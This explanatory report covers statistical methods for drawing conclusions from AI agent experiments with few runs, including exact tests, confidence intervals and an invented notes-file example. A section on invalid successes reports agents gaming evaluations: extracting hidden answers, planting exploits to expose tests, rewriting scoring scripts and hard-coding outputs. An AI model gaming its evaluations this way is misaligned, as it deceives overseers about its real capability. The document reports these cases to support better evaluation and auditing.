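# Drawing conclusions from agent experiments with only a few runs

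## What a small agent experiment is and what it is asked to show

A small agent experiment compares two or more versions of an AI agent when each version can attempt a task only a few times, commonly three to ten. An agent is a language model plus its harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, carries out its commands (such as opening a file or running a test) and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. Developers run these experiments to decide whether to keep a new model, tool or prompt. The same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so a handful of results reflect both the effect of a change and luck. Several methods exist for separating the two, and their advocates disagree about what so few results can support.

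### Agents, tasks and runs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that an agent evaluation tests the model and its harness together. The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to keep working for a stated length of time. On one set of 34 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 61% of its runs in OpenAI's Codex harness, but in 27% of its runs in Anthropic's Claude Code harness.

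A task is one piece of work with fixed starting conditions and a rule for success. A run is one complete attempt at one task by one version of the agent (Anthropic calls this a "trial"). A grader, which may be a set of automatic tests, another model or a person, then assigns the finished work a result, in the simplest case success or failure. That result can depend on where the threshold for success is set. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, the best rebuilds of one program passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests but count as failures because the benchmark requires 100%.

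A suite pass is one run on every task in a benchmark, and it yields a single overall score. Some papers also call a suite pass a run, so "three runs" can mean three attempts or several hundred.

Runs of the same agent on the same task can end differently, even under identical settings. Anthropic's guide gives each task its own success rate, the probability that a run succeeds, which might be 90% on one task and 50% on another. We can't observe this probability directly. Totals over a whole benchmark also vary. In *AgBench* (2026), a test of agents on personal devices, three passes through the same 60 tasks under unchanged settings differed by as many as six successes.

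### Why the runs are few

The most obvious reasons for doing only a few runs are money and time. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took the model 19 days. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a smaller program, a bioinformatics toolkit, in 14 hours for $251. At that lower price, testing two versions of an agent with five runs each would cost about $2,500 and take 140 hours of agent time. At the higher price, the same ten runs would cost $26,000 and take more than six months if done one after another. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Epoch AI does only three runs per task for its public leaderboard and caps each run at seven days.

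Repeating runs multiplies the cost of an experiment. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, a 2026 article on Hugging Face, describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Each run cost less than two dollars on average, but running everything eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

Grading an agent's attempt can cost more than running it. The same article puts the model fees for one attempt at PaperBench, where an agent must reproduce a machine-learning paper, at about $400 with OpenAI's older model o1. Grading that attempt costs $66 with a cheap model as judge and about $830 with o1. Developers still use human graders as the standard for checking automatic ones, but Anthropic describes human graders as slow and expensive, and the work often needs a specialist.

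Then somebody has to build the environment, which means installing the software, preparing the starting files, and making sure the agent cannot look up the answer. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) surveyed about 40 code repositories, found six that met its criteria, and kept only three because of the budget. A spending cap also removed two demanding tasks from the half of the study that used Claude. Such cuts are understandable, but they remove the most expensive work, which is often what the experimenter most wanted to learn about.

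### What an ablation must hold fixed

An arm is one version of the agent in a comparison, including all its settings. An ablation is a comparison between the full agent and the same agent with one component removed. *YouRA* (2026), which describes a system for autonomous research, reports four ablations. One removes a persistent record that the model reads and updates as it works. Across 30 matched comparisons (three models on ten tasks), removing any one of the four components lowered the score by more than chance would readily explain. The four drops were too similar to tell which component mattered most.

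A difference between arms can be attributed to the component only if everything else matches: the model and its version, the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each next token, or word fragment), the other tools, the task wording, the starting files, the time and token limits, and the grader. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that an ablation should have the same conditions and statistics as the main result, and that running it only once at a single setting is a common mistake.

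An agent's computation budget is easy to overlook, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising it changes the capability a test measures. Epoch AI warns against comparing its leaderboard with its earlier paper, partly because most attempts in the paper had a tenth of the leaderboard's token budget.

Khatri's study shows that a clean comparison is hard even for a careful experimenter. It tested AGENTS.md files, in which developers write down a repository's conventions for coding agents. Agents in one arm had no such guidance, those in another had the whole file in their instructions, and those in a third could consult a set of reference pages when they chose. Khatri deleted the original file from the workspace in all three arms so that no agent could find it by accident. But in two of the three repositories, the reference pages were roughly 10 and 18 times as long as the file,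 so the third arm differed in the amount of guidance available as well as in how agents got it. The first round of Claude's runs also took place on a different machine from the rest. Khatri recalculated without that round, and the success rates stayed between 53% and 55% in every arm.

Other differences between arms appear only in the logs. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) removed parts of an algorithm-designing agent across ten arms. The agents could search the web, so a gap between two arms could have arisen because one searched far more than the other. Smith counted the searches, found averages of 3 to 14 per run, about 1% of all tool calls, and judged the differences between arms immaterial.

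An experimenter cannot always hold every condition fixed at once. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that context files raised the cost of a run by over 20% on average, because agents followed the files' instructions and did more testing and exploring. If both arms get the same total budget, the arm with the context file has less left for everything else. If that arm gets a larger budget to compensate, the experiment compares a cheaper agent with a more expensive one. Either design is defensible if the experimenter chooses it before the runs begin and reports the choice.

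### The notes-file experiment

This report uses an invented experiment to compare methods on the same numbers. An engineer has an agent that works for many hours on one software task. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the harness has to condense or discard text from early in the run. The engineer suspects that the agent then repeats mistakes. To prevent this, the engineer adds a notes file where the agent records what it has tried and learned. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the task with no notes from earlier runs.

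The engineer can afford ten runs and arranges them in five cycles. In each cycle both arms attempt the task once, in random order.

| Cycle | With notes file | Without notes file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | failure |
| 2 | success | failure |
| 3 | failure | failure |
| 4 | success | success |
| 5 | success | failure |
| Total | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

In cycles 1, 2 and 5, only the run with the notes file succeeded. Statisticians call pairs with different outcomes discordant. In the other two cycles, both runs had the same outcome.

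### Four claims from the same ten runs

The most modest claim is that the agent can do the task. A single success supports it if the grader is sound. The agent without notes succeeded in cycle 4, so the claim holds for both arms. Many tests for dangerous capabilities are designed to check this claim. When AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the model completed the whole attack in three of them, which showed that it could do so despite the seven failures.

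A claim about how often the agent succeeds takes more runs to support. Four successes in five runs suggest a rate of about 80%, but an agent with a true rate of 50% would succeed at least four times in five runs 19% of the time (6 of the 32 equally likely sequences). The difference between 50% and 80% is large for anyone who means to rely on the agent. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

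The engineer mainly wants to know whether the arm with notes beats the arm without them on this task. The answer can be fairly clear even when both success rates are uncertain. In December 2026, AISI reported a stark contrast in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two models named in the title broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none. Most comparisons are less clear. On one of Khatri's tasks, Claude succeeded in two of three runs with no context file, one of three with the full file, and none of three with the reference pages. These results point against context files, but Khatri declined to draw a general conclusion because they came from one task with three runs per arm.

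The broadest claim is that notes files help on long software tasks. Ten runs on one task provide very little evidence about this, and a hundred more runs on the same task would not fix the problem, because notes may be unusually useful for that task. The evidence has to come from a range of tasks, so experimenters must choose between adding tasks and repeating each one more often. Khatri's full comparison covered 15 tasks for Claude and 17 for Codex, and success rates were nearly equal across the arms. Claude succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without context and 25 of 45 with each kind of context. On most tasks an agent either always succeeded or always failed, whatever context it had, and such tasks cannot reveal a benefit. Even results from a good range of tasks may not hold beyond them. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* points out that a clean ablation measures what a component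 contributes on one benchmark and leaves open whether it would help on another.

### The statistical vocabulary

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the arms do not differ. Gloaguen and colleagues found that context files written by developers raised success by 2.4% on average, with a p-value of 0.21. If the files made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in five. Readers often mistake the p-value for the probability that the files are useless.

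The false-positive rate is the share of experiments, among those whose arms do not differ, in which the experimenter still declares a difference. It is a property of the testing procedure, not of a single result. An experimenter who declares a difference only when the p-value is 0.05 or lower has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, assuming the test is valid and the data are examined only once.

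Power is the probability that a planned test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. It depends on the number of runs, the size of the difference and the strictness of the test. When power is low, the test will often miss the benefit of a useful component, so a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the component does nothing.

A prior assigns a probability to each possible success rate before the runs. If an engineer thinks an agent's success rate on a task is either 20% or 80%, and considers the two equally likely, the prior is 50% for each. Another engineer, with experience of similar agents, might choose different probabilities.

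The posterior is the same set of probabilities, updated with the results of the runs. A success is four times as probable at a rate of 80% as at a rate of 20%, so one success moves the first engineer from even odds to four to one for the higher rate, a posterior probability of 80%. A failure would have moved the odds to four to one for the lower rate.

### Five views of the evidence

Supporters of exact tests count the ways the successes could have been divided between the arms to work out how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Those who prioritize statistical power base the number of runs on the smallest difference worth detecting, and would rather give no verdict than test with too few runs. Bayesians state a prior, update it with each result, and report the probability that one arm is better. Advocates of sequential designs check the data after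 each result and stop once the evidence is sufficient, using rules that account for the repeated checks. AISI's open-source tool optstop applies a similar idea to language-model tests by allocating runs to where uncertainty is still high. Supporters of the last view borrow the repeated crossover from N-of-1 trials in medicine, in which one patient receives each treatment several times in random order. They compare the two arms within each cycle.

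## What a single success or an unbroken series of results establishes

The engineer can learn something about each arm of the notes-file experiment before comparing the two. Supporters of all five views largely agree on how to do this.

### One success

One valid success proves that an agent can do a task under the conditions of that run, even if all its other runs fail. The agent's success rate may still be very low. An agent with a true success rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs.

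A failure proves much less than a success about whether an agent has a capability. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. If AISI had made only three of those attempts, picked at random, there would have been a 29% chance that all three failed. Someone testing whether a capability exists therefore has good reason to try again after a failure, but after a success the money is better spent on checking that the result is genuine.

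### What can undo a success

A success can be worthless as evidence if the grader accepted bad work, if the agent looked up the answer instead of working it out, or if a set-up error made the task easier than intended.

Agents sometimes find the expected answer to a task instead of working it out. METR (2026), an organisation that tests how well AI models handle long tasks, examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Elsewhere, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated in the same type of harness, and the measured capability depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

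In a pilot study reported in *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code and data of published scientific models as originally released and asked them to improve the models. The agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favourable part of the test data, rewriting the scoring script or writing the final outputs directly into the code.

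For the main study, AGENT4SCI, Zhong and colleagues kept the test data away from the agent. A second agent scored the finished work on that data, and a third, the auditor, checked the record of the run for misconduct. The auditors flagged no runs. That would mean little if they were bad at spotting cheating, so the researchers also gave them the pilot runs, and auditors from three model families caught every known case.

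Repeated runs can all share the same flaw, so the experiment still needs an audit. If a finished solution had been left in the starting files of the notes-file experiment, every fresh copy would contain it, and five successes would be as misleading as one. Repeated failures can also mislead, because a broken test can reject correct work every time.

### The bound after an unbroken series

Suppose an agent's runs are independent and share the same true success rate, *p*. Each run then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

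A high success rate would make such a series very unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the series would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For five failures the bound is 45%. An agent with any higher rate would fail five times in a row less than 5% of the time. That is a statement about how often such a series would occur, and it doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 45%. A statement of that second kind needs a prior. (A Bayesian who began by treating all rates as equally likely would put the limit at 39%.)

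An agent with success rate *p* succeeds in all *n* runs with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.05^(1/*n*) on the success rate, which is 55% for five successes in five runs.

| Runs | Upper bound if all fail | Lower bound if all succeed | Rule of three (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 30% |
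| 30 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 97.0% | 3% |

The last column approximates the upper bound as 3 divided by *n*. This is close for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The approximation works well from about 30 runs upward, but at three runs it gives 100%, which rules out nothing, while the exact formula still rules out rates above 63%.

These bounds are loose at the sample sizes agent developers can afford. Three straight failures are compatible with an agent that succeeds more than half the time, and five straight successes are compatible with one that fails 40% of the time. Showing that a success rate is at least 90% takes 29 successes without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299 straight failures. One run of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, so 299 runs would cost about $777,000.

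### An interval for four successes in five

The arm with notes had one failure, so its results put both a lower and an upper limit on the success rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated experiments. Several such methods exist, and they give very different ranges for five runs.

The textbook method starts from the observed rate, 80%, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. The standard error, a measure of how much an observed rate varies from one experiment to the next, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5), or about 18 percentage points, so the interval runs from 45% to 115%. The upper limit is impossible because the method approximates the results with a symmetrical bell curve, which can extend past 100%. The method does worse with five successes in five, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval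 shrinks to a single point at 100%, which wrongly implies that five runs leave no uncertainty.

The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates the standard error differently. It takes each possible true rate *p* in turn, works out the standard error that *p* would imply, and keeps *p* if the observed 80% lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. In symbols, it keeps every *p* for which

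|0.8 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 5).

At *p* = 50%, the right-hand side is 44 points and the observed rate is 30 points away, so 50% is in the interval. At *p* = 30%, the right-hand side is 40 points and the gap is 50, so 30% is outside it. The interval runs from 38% to 96%. It can't pass 100%, because the standard error shrinks to zero as *p* approaches 100%.

Like the bound for an unbroken series, the Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. For four successes in five runs, its lower limit is the success rate *p* at which four or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%. Four successes can occur in five orders and five successes in one, so 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives 28%. The upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, so 1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, which gives 99.5%.

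A two-sided interval splits its 5% allowance between the two ends, so each limit uses 2.5%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for five successes in five runs therefore starts at 48%, while the one-sided bound in the table is 55%. Both figures are correct for their purposes, but a reader needs to know which one a developer has reported.

For the arm without notes, which had one success in five runs, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 4% to 62% and the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.5% to 72%.

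### How often the intervals contain the true rate

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true rate. Five runs have only six possible success totals, so coverage is easy to calculate by hand. An agent with a true rate of 80% succeeds in all five runs 33% of the time, and the textbook interval then collapses to 100% and misses the true rate. It also misses after zero or one success, so its coverage is 67%. The Wilson interval misses only after two or fewer successes, so its coverage is 94%. Clopper–Pearson misses only after zero or one success, so its coverage is 99%.

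Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested these methods on a much larger scale to choose the defaults for evalstats, a free software package for analysing AI evaluations. Arawjo simulated pass/fail results for 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. Sample size here means the number of test items, each attempted once, rather than the number of runs on one task. The formulas are the same, but the rate is an average over the items in a benchmark.

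| Method | Interval for 4 of 5 | Coverage, 5 runs at a true rate of 80% | Coverage, 15 test items (Arawjo's simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 45% to 115% | 67% | 69% |
| t-interval | 24% to 136% | 67% | 72% |
| Wilson | 38% to 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 28% to 99.5% | 99% | 99% |

The t-interval, the usual small-sample correction to the textbook method, widens the interval to allow for a poorly estimated standard error. It can't help when all the results are the same, because the estimated standard error is still zero. This happens often when the success rate is low. At a true rate of 2%, all 15 items fail 74% of the time. In its worst setting in Arawjo's simulations, the t-interval contained the true rate only 17% of the time, compared with worst-case figures of 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper–Pearson. Even with 100 items, the t-interval contained the true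 rate 91% of the time on average.

Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true score. The t-interval did better there, with 86% coverage at 15 items, but the Wilson interval's coverage was still higher, at 96%.

Choosing between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson is a matter of taste. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average in the simulations. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below that at some true rates, including the one in the five-run example. Arawjo recommends Wilson for samples of 10 to 100. The evalstats package gives no output for fewer than 15 items, a cutoff Arawjo describes as only loosely based on the simulations. It would therefore give none for the engineer's five runs per arm, although both formulas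 still work at that size.

The Wilson intervals for the two arms overlap between 38% and 62%. Arawjo warns that judging overlapping error bars by eye doesn't establish whether the arms differ. Each interval describes only one arm, so a comparison needs a calculation that uses both.

### Twelve successes in twelve runs

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run of AISI's Zero Energy test, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 successes for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

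The lower bounds are 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. They differ only because one model has one more completed run, so they are no evidence that the newer model is more reliable. The models differ more clearly in time and cost. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline is a best case, taken from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

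GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an infrastructure fault cut short. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the fault as unrelated to the test, which is a fair reason to leave the run out. Counting it as a failure would lower the bound from 76% to 66%. Whether to count interrupted runs can matter more when runs last for days, because a slow run has more time to hit a fault and may also be one that was going badly.

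The upper bound on GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would be 22% after 12 failed attempts and 63% after three. Either bound applies only to the conditions of the test. According to Thesis9, AISI accepts that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. More runs under the same configuration could not have corrected this. The successes still show that both Astra models can take over a hardened network from such a position, with their safeguards off and no security team responding. They don't show whether the models could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

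### The best result on each benchmark

AGENT4SCI treats a single improved score on a benchmark as evidence that automated improvement is possible there. Zhong and colleagues gave four agents 12 hours and eight high-end GPUs to improve on the best published model for each of 20 scientific benchmarks. At least one agent succeeded on every benchmark, with best gains ranging from 1.1% to 64.4%. The researchers do not rank the agents by average gain because long runs vary too much from one to the next.

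A small gain in a score is weaker evidence than a completed task, because a score can beat the published one by luck. Suppose each agent independently had a 50% chance of beating the published result on each benchmark. On average, at least one of the four agents would beat it on 94% of benchmarks, and there would be a 28% chance of this happening on all 20. The fact that it did happen on all 20 is therefore weak evidence by itself. Claude Opus 4.6's record is much harder to attribute to luck. It beat the published result on 18 of the 20 benchmarks. With even odds, an agent would do that well about once in 5,000 tries, and the result remains convincing after allowing for the choice of the best of four agents. Opus's largest gain, a 64.4% cut in error on a benchmark for modelling power grids, is also far too big to be noise. The 1.1% gain on a protein benchmark, however, would need repeating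 before anyone relied on it.

The researchers were right not to rank the models. Opus had the highest mean gain at 10.4%, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 9.6%. But more than half of Opus's average comes from two benchmarks, the power-grid one and one on images of Mars, and a single unlucky run on either could have put Sonnet first. Sonnet also had the best result on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus.

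## The case for exact tests

An exact test compares two arms by counting how many of the possible ways to divide the runs between them would have produced a gap at least as large as the observed one. It relies on the experimenter having assigned runs to arms at random, and it doesn't assume any particular distribution for the agent's results. The test is as valid with three runs per arm as with three hundred.

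Here, as in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019), a test is "exact" only if its false-positive rate never exceeds the stated level. The true rate may be well below that level.

### Eight cups of tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the reasoning with a small experiment in the chapter *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956, first published in 1935). A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and serves them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each kind and has to sort them.

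There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so someone who can't taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. Sixteen of the 70 choices have three of the four milk-first cups right. If she gets three right, the p-value is 17/70, or 24%, because it counts the perfect result as well as the 16 that equal hers. Fisher explains that the better result has to be included because a score can be rare in itself and still mean little if guessers often do better.

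With eight cups, a single mistake ruins her case, but in a larger experiment it need not. With six cups of each kind there are 924 possible choices, and 37 of them contain at most one mistake of each kind, so one mistake gives a p-value of 4%. The experimenter could also toss a coin for each of the eight cups. There are then 256 equally likely sequences, and the probability of getting seven or more cups right by guessing is 9/256, or 3.5%. But the coin will occasionally make all the cups the same, leaving her nothing to compare. An engineer who tossed a coin before each run could likewise end up with nearly all the runs in one arm.

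### What random assignment guarantees

The cups will also differ in temperature, strength and the thickness of the china. Fisher thought it impossible to remove all such differences, but argued that the test is valid anyway. Suppose these differences are already fixed and completely determine which four cups she will pick. If the experimenter now draws four cups at random to receive the milk first, the draw has a 1 in 70 chance of matching her choice, whatever that choice is.

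The argument fails without the random draw. If every milk-first cup also had sugar, she could separate the two groups by sweetness and would only have to guess which group was which. She would then classify every cup correctly half the time.

The same argument applies to agent runs. Each of the engineer's ten runs has its own machine, time of day, server load and luck. If the notes file makes no difference to any run, each would have ended the same way in either arm, and drawing five of the ten at random for the notes arm makes all 252 possible divisions of those results equally likely. This holds even if some runs had much better conditions than others, or if one bad hour on the provider's servers disrupted three runs in a row. But if the engineer did all the runs with notes on Monday and all the runs without them on Tuesday, a server fault on Tuesday would have the same effect as the sugar.

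Holding conditions fixed is still worthwhile, because it makes a real difference easier to detect. In Fisher's example, a mixture of Indian and China teas would leave the test valid but could mask the taste of the milk.

### The smallest possible p-value

With *n* runs in one arm and *m* in the other, the number of possible divisions is C(*n* + *m*, *n*), the number of ways to choose *n* items from *n* + *m*. At least one division, the real one, always counts as being as extreme as the result. The one-sided p-value therefore cannot fall below

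1 / C(*n* + *m*, *n*).

A one-sided p-value counts only gaps that favour the arm the experimenter expected to win. A two-sided p-value also counts equally extreme gaps in the other direction. In the table below, the two-sided p-value is double the one-sided one. According to Fay and Hunsberger, the most common two-sided form of the test adds up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one. The two methods agree when the arms are the same size. For the unequal arms in the last two rows, adding up the probabilities gives the same minimum p-value as the one-sided test.

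| Runs in each arm | Possible divisions | Smallest one-sided p-value | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 2 and 5 | 21 | 0.048 | 0.095 |
| 1 and 19 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

With three runs per arm, a one-sided exact test reaches p = 0.05 only if every run in one arm succeeds and every run in the other fails, and a two-sided test can't reach it at all. Fisher considered a tea-tasting experiment with three cups of each kind useless to anyone who ignores results that chance would produce one time in 20. Khatri tested a single task with three runs per arm, and Claude did best without a context file and worst with the reference pages. The one-sided p-value for the difference between those two arms is 3/15, or 0.2.

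The last row of the table is for an engineer who can afford only one run of an expensive new agent. The formula becomes 1/(*m* + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes 19 control runs. Even then, the new agent must succeed and all 19 controls must fail. If both arms cost the same per run, three runs of each is a better design, because it reaches the same minimum with six runs instead of 20. Running the new agent only once makes sense only when control runs are very cheap.

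### Ten loops against a pool of single attempts

Smith's study of an algorithm-designing agent, for example, used controls that needed little compute. The agent worked in a loop of 15 scored attempts, writing a program to find patterns in DNA, receiving a score and revising the program. Smith wanted to know whether the loop did better than asking the same model for a fresh program each time. A full run of the loop used about 111 million tokens and a single fresh attempt about one million, so Smith could compare ten loop runs per arm with pools of 114 and 88 single attempts, made with two different prompts.

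Since a loop gets 15 chances, the fair comparison is with the best of 15 single attempts. Smith drew 15 scores at random from each pool 5,000 times, and the best of the 15 averaged about 0.846 for both pools. The full loop averaged only 0.803. A stripped-down loop, whose prompt held little beyond the problem and the last attempt, averaged 0.891 and clearly beat both pools. Seven of the ten loop arms did not beat the 88-attempt pool. A large pool gives a precise estimate of how single attempts perform, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten loop runs. But the best of 15 depends heavily on the few highest scores in the pool, and two arms that beat one pool did not clearly beat the other.

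Smith also applied the one-against-many formula directly to a separate benchmark of real genomic data, where the best of 197 single attempts scored 0.876. If a new program is no different in kind from those attempts, it has a 1 in 198 chance of ranking above them all, a p-value of 0.005. One program, from a system that evolves code over many generations, ranked above them all with a score of 0.882. Two more runs of the same set-up then scored 0.805 and 0.702.

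The figure of 1 in 198 applies to one program chosen in advance, but Smith had scored 36 programs from systems of this kind. If all 36 were no different from the single attempts, one of them would top the combined list 36 times in 233, or 15% of the time. The winning program also came from a different system from the pool, as Smith acknowledges, so even a result that survived this correction could have reflected some other feature of that system.

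### Fisher's test on the notes-file experiment

Five of the ten runs in the notes-file experiment succeeded, four of them in the notes arm. Fisher's exact test holds the ten outcomes fixed and calculates how likely a random draw of five runs is to include each possible number of successes.

| Successes in the notes arm | Successes in the other arm | Divisions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 |
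| 3 | 2 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 25 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 252 |

There are five ways to choose four of the five successes and five ways to choose one of the five failures, which gives the 25. Adding the perfect split gives a one-sided p-value of 26/252, or 0.103. The two-sided value is 52/252, or 0.206. If the notes file had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about one time in ten.

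With five runs per arm, a new agent can reach a p-value below 0.05 only with five successes against none, five against one, or four against none, so the engineer's agent needed one more success.

### Barnard's test

Fisher's test considers only results with five successes in total, but a repeat of the experiment might produce three or seven. The statistician George Barnard proposed a test in 1945 that lets the total vary. It has four steps:

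1. List all possible results. Each arm can have zero to five successes, so there are 36.
2. Keep those at least as extreme as the real one. Here they are the six results in which the notes arm leads by three or more: 5–0, 5–1, 5–2, 4–0, 4–1 and 3–0.
3. Assume that both arms have the same success rate, *p*, and add up the probabilities of those six results.
4. Since nobody knows *p*, use the value that makes the sum largest.

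The sum is largest at *p* = 50%. All 1,024 sequences of success and failure in ten runs are then equally likely, and 56 of them give one of the six results. The one-sided p-value is 56/1,024, or 0.055, and the two-sided value is 0.109. Both are about half the p-values from Fisher's test.

Sorting the sequences by their total number of successes shows where the difference comes from.

| Total successes | Sequences with this total | Sequences with a lead of three or more | Share |
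|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 210 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 252 | 26 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 210 | 5 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 120 | 10 | 8.3% |
| Any other | 112 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,024 | 56 | 5.5% |

Fisher's test uses only the row for five successes, which has the highest share. Barnard's test averages over all the rows, including those where a lead of three is rare or impossible.

The same effect appears in larger experiments. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015) compares one success in ten with five in ten. There are 121 possible results if the total number of successes can vary, but only seven if it is fixed at six. The p-value for the same 20 outcomes ranges from 0.049 to 0.143, depending on the method.

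### Boschloo's test and the mid-p correction

Several rules can be used in step 2 of Barnard's test to decide which results are more extreme. Boschloo's test ranks results by their Fisher p-values, then follows steps 3 and 4 as before. In the notes-file experiment, it selects the same six results and also gives a p-value of 0.055.

With five runs per arm and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, a result of five successes against two is significant under Boschloo's test (p = 0.031) but not under Fisher's (p = 0.083). Fisher's test has a true false-positive rate of at most 1.1% in this setting, far below the permitted 5%. Boschloo's test has a rate of up to 3.1%, and it detects more real differences. Fay and Hunsberger report that this advantage over Fisher's test is general.

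The mid-p correction is a simpler way to make Fisher's test less cautious. It counts results equal to the observed one at half weight and more extreme results at full weight. For the notes file this gives (1 + 12.5)/252, or 0.054, which is very close to Barnard's figure. Unlike Fisher's test, it doesn't guarantee that the false-positive rate stays at or below the stated level. Fay and Hunsberger cite a check of 3,125 combinations of sample size and success rate, in which the false-positive rate of mid-p tests at the 5% level was at or below 5% in about 90% to 95% of cases. That is probably good enough for a decision about a notes file.

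### Is the number of successes fixed?

Statisticians have argued for more than 70 years about whether to treat the total number of successes as fixed. In the tea experiment both totals are fixed, since there are four cups of each kind and the woman knows it. The engineer chose to do five runs per arm, but the total of five successes was not set in advance. Critics say Fisher's test therefore analyses a different experiment from the one that took place, and misses real differences as a result. Fay and Hunsberger recommend tests that leave the total free when detecting a difference matters most, and Fisher's test when fast calculation matters most.

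Defenders reply that the total gives almost no information about which arm is better. Choi and colleagues give the example of four successes shared between two arms of ten runs each. Every split that favours one arm has a mirror image that favours the other, so a total of four favours neither. The statistician Frank Yates also objected that the case for Barnard's test depends too much on a fixed threshold such as 0.05, and thought researchers should report the p-value itself. According to Fay and Hunsberger, most of the statisticians who discussed Yates's paper, including Barnard, agreed with fixing the total.

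Random assignment also justifies Fisher's test. If the notes file has no effect on any run, the same five runs would have succeeded however the engineer divided them, so the total number of successes was fixed before the draw. Barnard's test also assumes that the runs are independent and share one success rate. A server fault that spoils three neighbouring runs would break that assumption, but Fisher's test would still be valid. An engineer who reports 0.055 instead of 0.103 is therefore relying on that assumption as well as on the random draw. That may be reasonable, but the engineer has to choose the test before seeing the results, because trying all four tests and reporting the smallest p-value removes the guaranteed limit on the rate of false positives.

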